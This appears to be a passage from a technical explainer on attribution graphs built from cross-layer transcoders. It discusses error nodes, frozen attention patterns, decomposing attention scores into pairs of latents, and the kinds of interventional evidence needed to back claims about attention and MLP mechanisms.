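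Error also builds up when transcoders replace the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder and tested it on prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. With their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of these prompts.

The graph for one prompt describes a local replacement model, which adds the reconstruction errors back and freezes the attention patterns and normalization divisors. This model matches the original's activations and output exactly by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two models use the same mechanisms. The error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there.

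Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from latents and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. On one prompt, the cross-layer graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for the per-layer graph.

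Path length could explain most of this difference. If the cross-layer graph accounts for 80 percent of the input at each step, a path of 2.3 steps avoids error nodes with probability $0.8^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. For the per-layer graph, the same calculation gives $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. The comparison is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt. But it suggests that the cross-layer graph scores higher mainly because it has fewer steps, which is an advantage only if the model doesn't actually perform the steps the graph leaves out.

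### Frozen attention patterns

Freezing the attention patterns keeps every head's attention weights at their values in the normal run. Let α be a head's attention weight from token *s* to an earlier token *t*, and let *V* be the matrix that turns the stream at *t* into what the head writes at *s*. Again leaving out normalization, latent *i* at *t* contributes

$$z_i(t)\; \alpha \; e_j \cdot (V d_i)$$

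to latent *j* at *s*. This is linear in $z_i$, so Ameisen and colleagues can add up such contributions exactly. The edge shows what the head moved, but not why the head attended to that token.

Suppose a latent *k* at the later token makes a head attend to place names. The head's attention weight on "Paris" is 0.9 when latent *k* is active and 0.1 when it is not. If the copied content would contribute 2.0 at a weight of 1, the head contributes 1.8 in the normal run and 0.2 when latent *k* is ablated. The graph attributes the whole 1.8 to the latent on "Paris" and has no edge from latent *k* for this effect.

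In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" had very little influence. They suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed. Their perturbation experiments also hold these patterns fixed, so they can't test this explanation.

To include the missing part, one can split the attention score between two tokens into contributions from pairs of latents. Elhage and colleagues studied the matrices that produce these scores in their earlier work on attention. A head's score is the dot product of the later token's query and the earlier token's key. If we write both residual streams as sums of latents, the score becomes

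$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{h}} \sum_{i,j} z_i(s)\, z_j(t)\; (W_Q d_i) \cdot (W_K d_j) \;+\; \text{terms with offsets and errors},$$

where *h* is the length of the query vector. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, each term also depends on the distance between the tokens.

With a hundred active latents at each token, one attention score has 10,000 such terms, one for each pair of latents. Errors also have a larger effect than in a single reconstruction, because the score multiplies the query by the key. If the latents supply 90 percent of the relevant part of each, the pairs account for only about 81 percent of the score.

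A large term doesn't necessarily explain why the head attends to a token, because attention weights depend on differences between scores. If latent *i* adds 3 to the score of every earlier token, the weights don't change. The useful quantity is how much more a pair adds to the attended token's score than latent *i* adds to the scores of other tokens.

Liu and Deng's ablations, described earlier, support part of this approach but don't test a particular pair of latents. If latents *i* and *j* jointly add 3 to a score, removing either one should lower the score by 3, and removing both should also lower it by 3, not 6. Testing a pair therefore requires ablating each latent separately and both together.

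SAEs on attention outputs don't explain attention patterns. They describe an attention block's output by encoding it, so unlike a transcoder, they can't compute it from the block's input. Replacement models built from cross-layer transcoders keep the original attention layers, as Barez and colleagues note, so they replace only part of the model.

### Graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues use their graphs to suggest mechanisms, not to prove them, and then test these mechanisms by changing latents in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku separated the computation of the last digit from an estimate of the size of the result. Reversing the sign of the latents for the final 6 left the size estimate mostly intact but changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the last digit one would get by adding 9 to itself. Reversing the latents for the 9 gave 91, however,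 although adding 6 to itself would give a final 2, or 92.

In a broader test of links between pairs of latents, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the upstream latent on the downstream one. This is good evidence for using graphs to find candidate links, but a graph could still be wrong about many individual links.

Another test compared the effects of making the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so most of the discrepancy at that point came from a difference in direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, which makes long paths less trustworthy than short ones.

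To intervene on a latent that writes to several layers, Ameisen and colleagues edit its contribution throughout a range of layers and let the model respond only after the last of them. If the latent writes at layers 4 to 6, and the layer 6 MLP depends on what layer 4 wrote, this procedure misses that dependence. For the acronym prompt, they chose the range that suppressed the output most, which makes the effects look larger than they would for a range chosen in advance.

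Graphs can be useful for targets other than the next token. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built cross-layer graphs that explain a linear classifier's score for a concept, and compared them with ordinary next-token graphs. The table shows what happened in Gemma 2 2B when they ablated latents found in only one of the two graphs.

| Concept | Ablated latents | Classifier's score before and after | Next token changed |
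|---|---|---|---|
| toxicity | only in the classifier graph | 102.5, 41.3 | 0% |
| toxicity | only in the next-token graph | 102.5, 101.8 | 100% |
| truthfulness | only in the classifier graph | 41.9, 29.8 | 25% |
| truthfulness | only in the next-token graph | 41.9, 41.8 | 100% |

For toxicity, each graph clearly identified latents that mattered for its own target. The graphs did this less clearly for truthfulness. Removing whole groups of latents doesn't test the edges between them, so these results provide little evidence about how attention and the MLPs produced either outcome.

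Treating a circuit graph as a hypothesis works well for wrong edges, because interventions can expose them, but it works less well for omissions, because the graph gives researchers no reason to test what it leaves out. A graph with frozen attention can't show that "National" changes an attention pattern, and a cross-layer graph that has merged several steps doesn't show the ones in between. Researchers can look for these omissions by repeating important interventions with attention free to change, and by building a per-layer graph for the same prompt.

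### Evidence for claims about attention and MLPs

In the acronym graph, latents for the word "Digital" have edges to latents at the last token that promote an answer with "D" in the right place. Ameisen and colleagues interpret these edges as attention heads copying information to the last token, where MLPs amplify it. One specific claim about this process would be that attention at layer *m* moves the "Digital" feature to the last token.

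| Evidence | Alternative it rules out |
|---|---|
| the feature appears at the last token only after the attention block of layer *m* | the feature was already there |
| the block's real output accounts for the rise in the feature's pre-activation | the MLP wrote it |
| ablating the feature only on the word "Digital", with attention frozen, weakens it at the last token | the heads copied something else from that word |
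| replacing what the heads copy with content from "Federal" produces the "Federal" feature instead | the heads write a fixed response to any word they attend to |

This evidence would show that attention moved the feature, but not why the heads attended to "Digital". Showing why would require identifying the pairs of latents that contribute to the attention score and running an ablation in which the attention patterns can change.

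The second claim is that the MLP at layer *m* computes the "say D" feature from the copied information.

| Evidence | Alternative it rules out |
|---|---|
| the MLP's input has little or no component along the "say D" direction | the MLP amplified an existing feature |
| the MLP's real output accounts for the rise in "say D" | the transcoder assigned the work to the wrong layer |
| changing only the "Digital" part of the MLP's input changes "say D" in its output | the MLP responded to something that occurs alongside it |
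| removing this MLP's contribution weakens "say D" at later layers | later MLPs write the feature independently |

The first test should measure the MLP input's component along the "say D" direction instead of training a new classifier on that input. A classifier can combine several inputs into "say D" by itself, so its success wouldn't show that the model had already combined them.

A cross-layer edge can't replace the second test, because it may include predicted outputs from several MLPs. The MLP's actual contribution can also be divided among its neurons, because an MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, apart from a fixed offset and any normalization at the end of the block. A researcher can therefore find which neurons supplied "say D" on this prompt without relying on a transcoder.
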